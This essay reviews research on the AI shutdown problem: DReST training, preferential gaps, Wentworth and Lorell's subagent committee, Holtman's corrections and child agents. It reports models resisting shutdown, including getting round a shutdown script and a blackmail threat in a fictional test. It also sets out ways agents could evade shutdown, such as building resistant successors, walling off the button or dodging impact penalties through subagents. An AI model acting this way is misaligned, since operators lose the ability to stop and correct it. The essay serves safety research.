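DReST probably doesn't just make every answer more random. Added noise would pull the rates towards 50%, but in two of the models DReST pushed the rate for small gains below that. The trained models also still took the action in at least 95% of answers when it improved the score at some length and lowered it at none, and in at most 8% when it lowered the expected score as well. Raising the randomness setting of the untrained Qwen model to 1.6 moved its rates by only about two percentage points.

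So DReST changes something about how the models treat shutdown, even in a kind of choice that was not in their training. But on the main test, all four still gave something up to influence shutdown in at least about two thirds of their answers. This counts against step 2 of Thornley's argument, on which an agent that chooses at random between two lengths won't give anything up to change their odds. The model with the highest entropy, gpt-oss-20b, did so in three quarters of its answers. More capable models might find it as wasteful as Thornley does to choose at random and still give something up to change the odds, but these don't satisfy the condition by default.

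Other researchers test whether models obey a shutdown request during a task, which is closer to what an operator needs to know. In the mathematics experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 often got round a shutdown script. In another experiment, which Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails and threatened to expose a supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of programming work and gave seven newer models a way to check that a request came from the authorised operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in real developers' sessions. The worst rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks, while Anthropic's Fable 5 and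 OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol never went above 0.3%. In a smaller set of trials without the check, Fable 5's rate on the command-line tasks was 23%, compared with zero when it could check. Some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine, often saying that the task came first or was almost finished. Most current models therefore rarely refuse a clear request that they can verify, but a model that stops reliably in one setting may not in another.

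### Whether training would keep the gaps

DReST creates gaps in an agent's preferences, but the agent will also be trained in other ways. Fine-tuning with an ordinary reward made all four language models choose less randomly. Qwen3-14B's entropy, for example, fell from 0.23 to 0.03. Ordinary fine-tuning also made Qwen and Granite somewhat more willing to give something up to influence shutdown, by about six and five percentage points respectively. Training a neutral model further with an ordinary reward would presumably tend to weaken its gaps in the same way.

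Thornley expects training to support the condition in step 2. If an agent fetching coffee doesn't mind which of two identical cups it takes, training will discourage it from bribing the barista for the right-hand cup, because the bribe wastes its user's money. This example depends on the user not caring about the cups either, but users often care how long an agent runs, since a longer run may finish the job. An ordinary reward for finishing jobs would then encourage the agent to pay for more time, even if it had learned to choose randomly between run lengths.

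The paper on the language-model experiments suggests that companies apply DReST throughout training, in the environments they already use. These environments would have to be deterministic and give the agent a visible way of affecting how long it runs, such as asking for more time. Keeping them deterministic avoids rewarding the agent for giving something up to get better odds. But much useful work involves chance, and a company would have to keep such work out of training or find another way to protect the gaps in the agent's preferences.

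Training seems more likely to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences than the agent itself is, even if it can rewrite itself. Thornley argues that money pumps give the agent no reason to fill them, provided it can make a plan and stick to it. Rewriting itself to value long runs would also use some of the paperclip agent's resources without bringing it more paperclips at any given run length, so a neutral agent would decline. Trammelling is also less of a worry if the agent already has complete preferences over the options it will face. The agent does have to keep disregarding the probabilities of different run lengths.

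It is also unclear whether random choices in small tasks show a lack of preference when much more is at stake. POST requires the lack of preference to persist however much one option is improved. In the language-model tests, DReST had its greatest effect when the model stood to gain least from influencing shutdown. We would expect this if training had produced a lack of preference that holds only for small improvements, or only a weak reluctance to give something up to influence shutdown. A model that turns down 0.4 points on a legal summary might still accept a much larger gain.

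Thornley is optimistic about POST because it is simple. To train an agent not to resist shutdown, developers have to teach it what counts as resisting, which depends on what people want. For example, the agent has to learn that avoiding shutdown by manipulating a user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by doing good work doesn't. The length of a run is easy to observe, so developers can accurately reward behaviour that fits POST, and simple conditions may carry over better to new situations. This is a sensible reason to prefer POST as a training target, but the tests so far don't establish that it generalises better than a trained dislike of resisting shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare POST with such alternatives.

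### What a neutral agent would neglect

Neutral agents can act recklessly, as a person might if they were certain that nothing could change their chance of dying. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working, which carries a 1% chance of being shut down straight afterwards, or $2 by stealing, which carries a 99% chance. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. Working earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3. But stealing earns a dollar more whether the agent is shut down straight afterwards or keeps running, so a neutral agent steals.

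Thornley accepts this and replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down. They can then retrain it to care about breaking the law, and repeat this for each new kind of bad behaviour. Developers would have to get POST right the first time but could correct everything else later. The reply is convincing for faults that people notice and can fix. A neutral agent also has no reason to give anything up to hide its faults and run longer, which makes them easier to notice. But if its first reckless act does irreversible harm to other people, retraining it can't undo that harm.

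Neutral agents can still care about avoiding accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count as being shut down earlier. Suppose a robot that collects rubbish will receive the signal at step 5 whatever it does. If it crosses a road through traffic, it has an even chance of earning either 4 in total, 1 at each of four steps, or nothing, which averages 2. It waits for a gap instead, because waiting earns it 3 for certain.

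A signal that somebody sends by mistake still counts as shutdown, though, so a neutral agent would use no resources to stop a cleaner from leaning on the button. Nor would it use any to repair a broken button, because the repair would only shift probability towards shorter runs. Such an agent could be shutdownable without being corrigible, and people would have to protect and repair the button themselves.

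A neutral agent might block its only shutdown button by accident. For example, it might build its paperclip factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient place. Doing so wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes, and is consistent with neutrality. Thornley proposes having several ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident. His answer to the worry that a neutral agent would build other agents that resist shutdown depends on how hard such agents are to make.

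### Resistance that neutrality allows

In some cases a neutral agent has a motive to resist shutdown on purpose. In a variant of the paperclip example, the agent expects 10 paperclips if it resists and gets a long run, because surviving would be a sign that it is powerful. Resisting is now worse in a short run and better in a long one, so neutrality no longer determines what the agent does. If the agent values a paperclip equally at both lengths, Neutrality+ favours resisting, because resisting totals 0 + 10 paperclips and not resisting totals 1 + 3.

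Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist shutdown would be an even better sign of the agent's power, so the agent would prefer to put almost no effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail. He also expects that being left running after not resisting would be good news for the agent, since it would suggest that people are willing to let it pursue its goals. These replies give reason to think the agent wouldn't struggle hard, but they depend on what it believes about itself and its operators, which the proposal doesn't control.

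Commitments made in advance are a more general difficulty. In the example of the good and bad days, an agent could pay 10 cents a run to commit itself to preventing the press on good days and causing it on bad ones. It would then earn $9.90 instead of an average of $6 in long runs, and 90 cents instead of $1 in short ones. If it values a dollar equally at both lengths, it compares the sums of these earnings, $10.80 with the commitment and $7 without. Under Neutrality+ it would therefore make the commitment, and would pay up to $2 a run to do so.

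Soares and colleagues found the same fault, which they called managing the news, in agents built to be indifferent to shutdown. Thornley grants that his agents share it, but points out that they would have to arrange any interference before learning whether the day is good. Once the agent knows that it is, preventing the button from being pressed would lower its earnings from $10 to $9.90 in a long run and from $1 to 90 cents in a short one, so it leaves the button alone. It could interfere by, for example, building a robot beforehand that guards the button only on good days. But building the robot uses up resources, and since a neutral agent won't spend more to hide it, people would probably notice.

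How reassuring this is depends on how many resources a commitment takes. A physical robot takes many, but a program might be able to bind itself by leaving a short script running on another computer. If the commitment takes few enough resources, a neutral agent will make it, and its operators will have to find the script before the good day comes.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents much less useful. In a gridworld where pressing the button gives the agent time to reach a huge pile of coins, an agent trained with DReST still presses it only half the time, however large the pile. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same trajectory length. He likens the agent to someone who refuses to pay tax, reasoning that they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail,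 and ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley answers a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Refusing because you would rather have the $10 whether or not somebody smashes the windscreen is a mistake, since you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a smashed one. The neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own preferences. This defends the agent's reasoning, but Thorstad is objecting on behalf of its users, who may well prefer the long run. In the legal example, a neutral model that declines to write the script has an expected score of 5.10 instead of 5.50.

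Neutrality will make an agent only slightly less useful where people decide how long it runs and it only has to work well in the meantime, since a neutral agent can still invest for the future. The loss will be larger where the agent is supposed to keep itself going, for instance by asking for more computing time before a long job runs out of it. Cullen and colleagues included such a request among the actions that a neutral model should not give anything up to take, but a company selling agents for long jobs might want its models to make it.

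## Building a shutdownable agent from two subagents

A committee whose members all hold vetoes has preferential gaps whenever its members disagree, so a designer who wants such gaps could build a committee instead of training a single agent to have them. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, suggest a committee of two subagents that are real parts of the machine, not just a way of describing it. The proposal aims to get past the obstacles that had stopped Soares and colleagues, not to solve the whole shutdown problem, so it keeps their simple set-up, in which the agent acts once before people decide whether to press the button and once after. It also assumes that somebody can supply two utility functions, one for normal work (u₁) and one for shutting down (u₂), although nobody yet knows how to write them.

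### Two members with opposite assumptions

The work member maximises u₁ and plans as though the button will certainly stay unpressed. The shutdown member maximises u₂ and plans as though somebody will certainly press it. Writing E for expected value, they maximise:

- **Work member:** E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations]
- **Shutdown member:** E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations]

The agent takes an action only if both subagents approve it. If either vetoes it, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. The subagents can negotiate and sign binding contracts.

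Wentworth and Lorell expect the two subagents to begin by betting all their influence on whether the button will be pressed. The work subagent will control the agent's second action if nobody presses the button, and the shutdown subagent will control it if somebody does. The work subagent plans as though nobody will press the button and the shutdown subagent plans as though somebody will, so each thinks it is giving up nothing. Once the agent sees whether the button was pressed, one subagent has complete control, so the agent keeps working if nobody pressed it and shuts down if somebody did.

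The vetoes preserve the agent's ability to shut down properly. The utility-indifferent agent chose machinery software that ignored the button, because its correction compensated it for a bad shutdown. The committee's shutdown member gets no such compensation. It plans for a shutdown, and with this software the machines would keep running after one. That is worse for the member than doing nothing, so it vetoes the software. It would also veto most child agents that cared only about work.

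Wentworth and Lorell also claim that neither member has a reason to influence the button. They are less confident about this than about the rest of the argument, and the claim depends on what "do" means in the two formulas.

### Conditioning and the do operation

Ordinary conditioning treats a fact as evidence. If we learn that somebody pressed a shutdown button, for example, we infer that something had probably gone wrong. The do operation, which comes from the mathematics of cause and effect, instead sets the button's state directly. It removes the influence of everything that would normally lead to a press but keeps the effects of a press. An agent that plans under do(button = pressed) prepares for those effects, but it infers nothing about what led to the press and treats the press as something that none of its actions could have prevented.

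The intervention do(button = unpressed) removes the fault that led the utility-indifferent agent to build an arm that presses the button whenever a coin lands tails. That agent treated an unpressed button as evidence of heads. Under the intervention, the coin still lands tails half the time, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm and has no reason to build it.

One commenter thought that the committee would still manipulate the button, and gave an example in which somebody has entered the agent in a lottery for paperclips. If the agent wins, it also gains control of its button. There are three equally likely cases:

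- Somebody presses the button, and both members get 0.
- Nobody presses the button, and both members get 0.
- The agent wins and controls the button. The work member gets 6 and the shutdown member gets −6.

The members can decide in advance whether the agent will press the button if it wins. The table shows what each of them expects.

| Plan if the agent wins | Work member, conditioning | Shutdown member, conditioning | Work member, do | Shutdown member, do |
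|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it unpressed | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

With ordinary conditioning, both members gain 3 by agreeing to leave the button unpressed. This plan moves the winning case from the pressed cases, the only ones the shutdown member considers, to the unpressed cases, the only ones the work member considers. Under the do operation, each member counts all three cases whatever the plan, so neither cares which plan they choose. Wentworth gave this answer, and the commenter confirmed that they had used ordinary conditioning and could find no such flaw in the causal version.

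Causal versions of utility indifference already existed. Another commenter pointed out that Nate Soares had once written down one that needs no subagents. The agent's utility is:

- u₁ + E[u₂ | do(button = pressed)] if nobody presses the button;
- u₂ + E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed)] if somebody does.

This agent always cares about both goals. But the formula uses the do operation only for the outcome that didn't happen, so taken literally it still rewards building the arm. Suppose u₂ doesn't depend on the coin. If the agent builds the arm, its working utility is 10 on heads. On tails, the arm presses the button, and the formula credits the agent with the 5 it would have expected without a press. The average is 7.5, compared with 5 if the agent only watches the toss. The two subagents avoid this problem because each applies the do operation to everything it plans.

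### Why the members wouldn't merge in the usual way

Wentworth and Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members of a committee will sign contracts that turn it into a single maximiser. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* treats this as a main reason why incomplete preferences don't easily solve the problem. One reader asked what would stop the work member and the shutdown member from doing the same. For example, the work member could agree to let the agent sleep in some cases where it would make few paperclips, if the shutdown member agreed to keep it awake in equally many cases where it would make a lot. The agent would sleep as often as before and make more paperclips.

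Wentworth answered that the members bet on the button first, because each expects to lose nothing by it. Both members must then find any later contract acceptable given that bet. The shutdown member now plans as though the agent will certainly sleep, so the work member can't offer it any more sleep. The shutdown member vetoes any contract that would keep the agent awake in some cases, because that would make it worse off.

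The same reader worried that members with limited reasoning ability might think of the harmful contract before the bet, and suggested giving them a hint or making the bet the first deal they consider. Wentworth doubts that such limits matter in practice for a mind even moderately more capable than a human. He compares this to predicting the behaviour of a gas. Anyone who knows the standard statistical formula can do nearly as well as a far greater intelligence, because chaos destroys the rest of the useful information. Even if he is right, developers would need another safeguard for less capable machines, and a hint seems easy to add.

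The members may still merge into something like a single maximiser. Another reader suspected that the committee violates the independence axiom, because while the button is undecided both members expect to take control, so both should prefer this to a guaranteed press or a guaranteed absence of one. Wentworth wasn't convinced, since the members would bargain over such choices along with everything else. He expects them to combine into an expected-utility maximiser of some kind, whose "probability" of a press mostly reflects their bargaining power. If *w* is the work member's share of that power, the merged agent chooses its first action to maximise

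*w* × E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed)] + (1 − *w*) × E[u₂ | do(button = pressed)].

An ordinary maximiser would weight the two outcomes by their real probabilities instead of *w* and 1 − *w*, so it would have a reason to change those probabilities. In this design, nothing the agent does in the world changes *w*, so the members can merge without the motive for manipulation that a merger usually creates. The bet also fits the general rule that when members who disagree about the facts merge, the better predictor gets more weight. The work member gives a press a probability of zero, so a press reduces its weight to zero.

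### Why plain Nash bargaining fails

Wentworth and Lorell don't specify how the members reach agreement. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* tries a standard method, named after the mathematician John Nash, which chooses the option with the highest product of the two sides' utilities. It is the only method that satisfies four conditions:

- Changing the scale of either side's utilities makes no difference.
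- No other option would be better for one side without being worse for the other.
- Adding options that the sides reject doesn't change the result.
- It doesn't matter which side we list first.

The essay gives the two sides a working utility, U_N, and a shutdown utility, U_S, both between 0 and 1. U_S is 1 if somebody presses the button and the agent shuts down, and 0 if somebody presses and it doesn't. If nobody presses, U_S has some constant value *k*. The agent maximises the expected value of

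U = U_N × U_S.

This makes the agent shut down when the button is pressed. Suppose U_N is 0.9 if the agent keeps working and 0.3 if it shuts down. After a press, shutting down is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and ignoring the press is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, however much work the agent could do.

Before a press, however, the agent's expected utility is

P(press) × 0.3 + (1 − P(press)) × 0.9*k*.

If *k* is 1, an unpressed button is worth 0.9 and a pressed one 0.3, so the agent will try to prevent a press. With an even chance of a press, its expected utility is 0.6. It would give up 0.1 of working utility in both cases to cut that chance to 10%, because its expected utility would rise to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. If *k* is 0.2, an unpressed button is worth only 0.18, and the agent has a reason to cause a press. The two outcomes are equal if *k* is one third, but a slight improvement in the agent's working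 prospects makes them unequal. Soares and colleagues found the same trilemma for an agent with one utility function, and it recurs here because the product is a single utility function.

Nash's method multiplies the two sides' expected utilities, whereas the essay takes the expected value of the product of their utilities. In this example, the agent interferes under either method. When *k* is 1 and the agent obeys the button, the shutdown side's expected utility is always 1, so the agent still compares 0.6 with 0.74.

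The essay's two sides share the real probability of a press, so it does not claim to refute Wentworth and Lorell. If we instead multiply the utilities that the members expect under their opposite assumptions, leaving the button alone is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and paying to prevent a press is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the agent leaves the button alone. The members' assumptions about the button therefore prevent manipulation, which the bargaining rule can't do by itself. The essay suggests trying other rules, such as Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining, but any rule that gives both sides the real probability will have to deal with the same motive to manipulate the button.

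### A button that nobody can reach

A member that thinks it can't affect the button has no reason to protect it either. Wentworth confirmed to a reader that the shutdown member wouldn't veto removing the button, because it plans as though the button will be pressed anyway. The hope is that the work member won't bother to remove the button, since it doesn't expect a press. But if removing the button helped with the work, neither member would object. The proposal also gives the agent no reason to protect its operators. Wentworth and Lorell say the agent wouldn't particularly care if its actions killed the operators as a side effect.

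The subagents do care about the signal that tells the agent whether somebody has pressed the button. If a faulty wire reversed the signal one time in ten, each subagent would expect to lose control one time in ten even when it was right about the button. Wentworth concludes that the agent would interfere with the signal only to make it more accurate.

The commenter with the lottery example argued that the same motive could lead both members to keep people away from the button, since people can cause errors by cutting wires or standing between the button and a camera. The members might put the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors, with no people inside. Neither has a reason to veto this, because in their plans it doesn't change whether anybody presses the button. But the operators would then have no way to shut the agent down. This seems to me the most serious objection to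 the design, because it requires no mistake by either member.

### Bets that the agent would lose

The members' assumptions about the button are false, and an outsider could profit from them. Suppose there is an even chance that an operator will push the button, and somebody offers the agent a 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if the button's state doesn't match the operator's action. The work member plans as though the button will stay unpressed even if the operator pushes it, and the shutdown member plans as though it will go down even if nobody touches it. Each therefore sees an even chance of a mismatch. If both value money, both approve the purchase and expect to gain 10 cents. But a working button always matches the operator's action, so the agent loses 40 cents each time.

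When a commenter raised this problem, Wentworth replied that a corrigible agent will probably have to be inefficient in some ways, but that he would like to avoid this inefficiency. He first suggested adding a third subagent that uses accurate beliefs and cares only about winning bets against the other two. It would keep the agent's overall probabilities sensible, but he didn't know whether it would bring back a motive to influence the button. He and Lorell had a similar worry about bets with outsiders who have accurate beliefs.

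Thornley objected that it might be hard to keep the subagents so badly mistaken, and that the mistake might spread to their other beliefs. Wentworth agreed. The agent doesn't strictly have to believe anything false, because it could keep an accurate model of the world and apply the do operation only when it plans. That would help stop the error from spreading, but the agent would still buy the ticket. Another reader thought this broke one of the problem's original rules, since Soares and colleagues had wanted an agent that obeyed the button without acting on false beliefs.

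### Vetoes and the default action

The default action has to be fairly harmless, because the agent falls back on it whenever the members disagree. Doing nothing is the obvious choice, but it might be the shutdown member's favourite option, in which case that member would veto everything else and the agent would never do any work. Wentworth and Lorell therefore need a shutdown goal that some other action serves better than doing nothing. One reader suggested adding an action whose only effect is to give the shutdown member an extra point of utility, so that it has something to bargain for. Another thought that choosing a good default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem. The difficulty depends on what the agent controls, since doing nothing is safe for a program that summarises documents but unsafe for one that is steering a lorry.

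Thornley asked whether the vetoes would also prevent long-term investment. In Thornley's example, if there is no shutdown, the default action gives utilities of 0, 0, 0, ... at successive steps, and investing gives −1, 10, 10, .... People would usually want the agent to invest. But the shutdown member plans for a shutdown at the second step, so it seems to compare −1 with 0 and veto the investment. Wentworth replied that those utilities are the work member's, and the shutdown member may value the same actions differently. This answers the example as given, but the shutdown member's goal could still cause problems. If it penalised leaving unfinished projects behind, it would block many investments, and if it ignored them, it would offer little protection against a messy shutdown.

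Wentworth and Lorell would like to give the work member most of the bargaining power, so that people can see how the machine behaves when it mainly pursues its working goal. A commenter objected that this is hard to reconcile with a true veto. Either member could demand an equal share and threaten to block everything until it got one. The commenter considered three ways to weaken such threats:

- giving the members different amounts of computing power;
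- making some vetoes work only part of the time;
- giving the members different expectations about how the other will respond.

The second would weaken the protection that the vetoes provide, and the third might distort how the agent deals with other agents. The bet on the button determines which member controls the second action, but the members still have to agree on the first. A shutdown member that refuses to compromise could therefore make the agent spend the first step preparing to stop.

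One subagent might also try to destroy the other, along with its veto, before anybody presses the button. If one became much more capable, it might try to outwit the other. Wentworth and Lorell list escape from the negotiation as an unsolved problem and assume for now that it doesn't happen.

### More than one chance to press

One reader described a deal that would make the button useless after the first round. The subagents could build a successor that shuts down if somebody presses the button in that round, and otherwise pursues the working goal forever. Each subagent would think it had won. If nobody pressed the button in the first round, which is likely when the machine has barely started, the successor would have no further use for it and might eventually destroy it. Another reader replied that the basic model has only two steps and one chance to press the button, so the agent only has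 to respond to that press.

For a longer run, Wentworth and Lorell add a shutdown member for every time at which somebody might first press the button. The member for time T maximises

E[u₂ | do(unpressed before T, pressed at T), observations],

and the work member plans as though the button will stay unpressed throughout. This blocks the first-round deal, because the member that plans for a first press at the fifth step would veto a successor that ignored it. The cost is a larger number of vetoes. An agent with a thousand chances to be shut down would need 1,001 members, and if each had an independent 1% chance of vetoing a plan, the plan would almost never go ahead.

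Another commenter pointed out that adding members would make those with neighbouring times more alike, so their vetoes wouldn't be independent. The original critic found this plausible for shutdown but not for richer instructions. Wentworth and Lorell hope to extend the design to any channel through which people steer a machine, with a member for each possible sequence of instructions. Ten yes-or-no instructions allow 1,024 sequences, and a member for a request for a power station would have little in common with one for a request for a chocolate cake.

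### Doing without the members

One reader suggested replacing the committee with a single agent that takes an action only if it is at least as good as the default under every expected utility. This agent would need another rule for choosing among the actions that pass. It would keep the do operation and the effect of the vetoes but have no members to threaten, deceive or destroy one another. Much of the difficulty of bargaining therefore comes from building the members as separate agents, which the protection against manipulation doesn't seem to require. The false assumptions, the choice of default and the unprotected button would remain problems for the single agent.

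Someone who only wants the agent to stop could use a timer instead. Wentworth agreed that this would probably be simpler, although a timer would still need a good shutdown goal. He prefers to study the button because a timer avoids the puzzling part of corrigibility: how to make an agent respond to people's decisions without trying to control them.

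## Why an agent might build child agents, and whether they would shut down

The work member and the shutdown member are parts of one machine, so both stop when the machine does. A child agent can keep running after its parent shuts down, so an agent could obey every shutdown command and still leave behind a child that its operators can't stop.

### Reasons to build a child agent

The most ordinary reason to build a child agent is to divide work. An agent that runs a car factory can make more cars if it builds a second assembly line and puts another agent in charge of it. It can have this reason without any motive to avoid shutdown.

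An agent might also build a child to commit itself to a future action. Suppose one agent would deliver goods to another today in return for payment tomorrow. Once the buyer has the goods, it has a reason to keep its money, so the seller won't deliver. But the buyer could give the money to a child that will pay the seller even if the buyer later objects, and let the seller inspect the child's instructions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, gives subagents with auditable instructions as an example of a credible commitment. Such a child is useful only if its parent can't stop it. Its operators could still keep a way to stop it, but the seller would then have to trust them not to use it.

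An agent can also use a child to pursue its goal after it shuts down. If it values cars no matter who makes them, it gains by leaving behind a child that keeps making them. It can do this without touching the shutdown button or misleading anyone about it.

Finally, a child can do things that a restriction discourages its parent from doing. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) gives an example of this with an impact penalty, which lowers an agent's reward if it changes the world, or its own power over the world, too much. A robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. It starts eight moves from a red button, where the penalty is zero, and the penalty grows as the robot gets closer to the red button. The short route to the blue button passes near the red one, so if the penalty is large, the robot has to take a long detour. But it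 could stay still and build a second robot that takes the short route. Even when the second robot is one move from the red button, the penalty is zero, because the first is still eight moves away.

This works only if the parent gives up some control over its child. If it could order the child onto the red button, it would have more power to get the button pressed, and the penalty would rise. Another version of the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The parent can get around this version by programming its child to wait two turns and then do as it likes. The parent does nothing from then on, so it incurs no further penalty.

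The obvious fix is to extend the penalty to whatever the child could do, but the designer then has to define a child. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling past the red button could do the same job as the second robot, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder might have decided to do instead. Shutdown raises the same difficulty, because a rule about when an agent itself stops may not cover what it has set in motion.

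### The successor requirement

One of Soares and colleagues' five conditions for solving the shutdown problem is that the agent's utility function must give it a reason to build child agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. They did not want the agent to pursue this without limit, since it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. But they could not say how much time and effort it should devote to this.

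The requirement also shows why designers can't simply forbid an agent to do anything that makes a button press less likely. Programmers would want to encourage an agent to take extra trouble to make its children stoppable, but this may reassure them and so make them less likely to press the button.

A car factory example shows why an agent might fail to meet the requirement. Koen Holtman introduced it in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), and Wentworth later used it for a simpler case. An agent can build one of two child agents. Both make one petrol car per step, but the obedient child switches to electric cars when somebody presses a button, while the resistant child ignores the button. Suppose the factory runs for ten steps, with an even chance that somebody presses the button after the fourth.

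| Child | Petrol cars if nobody presses | Petrol cars if somebody presses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Obedient | 10 | 4 | 7 |

An agent that counts only petrol cars builds the resistant child, and would give up almost three cars to do so.

An agent with the utility-indifference correction plans as though nobody will press the button, so it expects ten cars from either child. As with the machinery software, it would leave out the stop function to save even a hundredth of a car, no matter how much harm the resistant child would do after someone pressed the button.

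### Holtman's proposed solution

Holtman claims that his agent meets all five conditions and a sixth, that it maintains the equipment it will need to shut down acceptably. In his simulated factory, the agent makes ten cars per step. A petrol car is worth 2 points before the button press and −2 after it, and an electric car is always worth 1. People will press the button at the end of the sixth step unless the agent gives up some production to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, the agent lobbies for a later press. Holtman adds a correction like the one in utility indifference, but calculates it at the moment of the press. It equals what an agent with the normal goal could earn from then on, minus what an agent with the post-press goal could earn. With this correction, the simulated agent stops lobbying.

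Holtman then let the agent build a second assembly line that makes only petrol cars, with a child in charge. The agent could choose an obedient child, which stops when its parent sends a signal, or a resistant child, which never stops. Both kinds took the same amount of resources to build. The table gives the results for four versions of the parent.

| Version of the parent | Child it builds | Does it lobby? |
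|---|---|---|
| No correction | Obedient | Yes |
| Full correction | Indifferent between the two | No |
| Full correction and a penalty for poor prospects after a press | Obedient | No |
| 90% of the correction | Obedient | A little |

The penalty is 10,000 points, and it applies whenever an agent with the post-press goal could no longer earn at least 5.

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's shutdown proposal cited this work as a solution they had overlooked. Wentworth spent about an hour on the paper and concluded that it basically didn't work. Until the button is pressed, the agent acts as though it will pursue its normal goal forever, and an obedient child would serve that goal less well after a press. He therefore expected the agent with the full correction to prefer the resistant child and, less confidently, expected the same of the version with the penalty. The commenter replied that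 in the simulation the agent was indifferent without the penalty and preferred the obedient child with it, and offered to code any counterexample Wentworth could describe. Wentworth answered with the case of the two car-making children.

Holtman and Wentworth are both right about the agent that has Holtman's correction but no penalty, but for different kinds of child. The correction makes the agent plan as though it would keep its normal goal after a press, and with that goal it would never send the stop signal. In the simulation, the obedient child stops only when it gets this signal, so the agent expects both children to make the same number of cars. Wentworth's obedient child responds to the button itself, so the agent expects a press to make the child switch to electric cars, even though the agent plans as though its own goal would stay the same. If we ignore the discount that Holtman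 applies to later rewards, the resistant child is worth 20 points. The obedient child is worth 20 without a press and 14 with one, or 17 on average, so the agent prefers the resistant child.

This is a serious problem because operators have good reason to want children that respond directly to the button. A child that waits for its parent's signal will keep going if the parent breaks down or fails to send one.

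Holtman also proves that his agent has a reason to preserve its own shutdown goal. Wentworth suspected a mistake in the proof, but the proof is about an agent that changes itself, so it doesn't conflict with his objection. Suppose that normal work is worth 10 and a proper shutdown is worth 6, so the correction is 4. If the agent damages its shutdown goal, it might earn only 2 after a press. The correction stays at 4, because an undamaged agent could still earn 6. The agent therefore expects 2 + 4 = 6 after a press instead of 10, and loses by damaging its goal. Now suppose that it leaves its goal alone but builds a resistant child, which does so much harm that even an undamaged agent could earn only 2. The correction rises to 8, so the agent still expects 2 + 8 = 10 and loses nothing by building the child.

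That leaves only the penalty to deter the parent from building resistant children, and it deters only the building of those that do enough harm. Suppose that after a press the parent could earn 10 points a step by making electric cars, while a small resistant child lost 2 points a step by making one petrol car. The total would be 8 points a step, which is above the minimum of 5, so the penalty would not apply.

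Holtman acknowledges another gap. A child that makes petrol engines instead of whole cars has no effect on the score after a press, so none of his simulated agents has a reason to give it a stop function. He expects capable agents will usually want children they can stop and redirect, because they can't be sure which sub-goals they will have later, and his case for meeting the successor requirement assumes this will be enough. But the operators may not be able to stop a child that its parent can redirect. He also suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions the cheapest to buy. This is a more practical safeguard, since an agent would then choose them to save money.

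### Counting children as part of the agent

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines shutdown to include an agent's subagents. In its model, the agent acts, a person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the agent then decides whether to obey. Whether the system actually shuts down is a separate event, which requires all its subagents to have shut down too. An agent that launches a child agent that resists shutdown, and later switches itself off, therefore does not count as shut down even though it decided to obey.

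They call an agent obedient if

P(everything has shut down | do(request shutdown)) = 1.

This is a strict standard for an agent with many children. If it launched a hundred, and each independently had a 99% chance of stopping on request, the chance that all of them stopped would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Obedience is one of three conditions in what Carey and Everitt call shutdown instructability. The agent must also ensure that people ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, it would be better than letting the agent continue. Finally, shutting down must never be expected to leave people worse off than some neutral level. Without this last condition, an agent could make itself indispensable, for example by having its children run services that would collapse if it shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent meets all three conditions, its expected value for people is at least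 neutral.

They also compare utility indifference with causal indifference, a method from Jessica Taylor that uses the do operation. A causally indifferent agent maximises

E[normal utility | do(no request)] + E[shutdown utility | do(request)].

Let the shutdown utility be −*k* if anything is still running after a request, and 0 otherwise. With no request, both of the children in the car factory make ten cars. The resistant child is therefore worth 10 − *k* to the agent, and the obedient child is worth 10. If adding the stop function reduced the obedient child's output to nine cars, the agent would still build that child as long as *k* was greater than 1. This improves on utility indifference, because the agent will give up some of its normal work to keep its children stoppable.

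A designer who wants an agent's children to shut down with it still has to define what counts as a child. Carey and Everitt note that switching a system off may achieve nothing if it has outsourced its work to other agents. In an example from Holtman, an agent subsidises a hobby club where people build petrol engines for fun, and the engines go into its cars. Once someone presses the shutdown button, the agent should presumably stop the subsidies, but it isn't clear that it has any right to disband the club. If the definition of a child is too narrow, the agent can keep its work going through something the definition leaves out, but a definition that is too broad may lead it to interfere with people who once worked with it.

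### What the two-member committee would build

One commenter thought Wentworth and Lorell's two-member design was closely related to causal indifference, and the two do treat the car factory alike. The work member expects ten cars from either the obedient child or the resistant one. If its utility function counts a running child as a failed shutdown, the shutdown member vetoes the resistant child, so the committee can agree on the obedient one. Wentworth wants this to apply to the children's own children too, and it should if the shutdown member can predict what a child will build.

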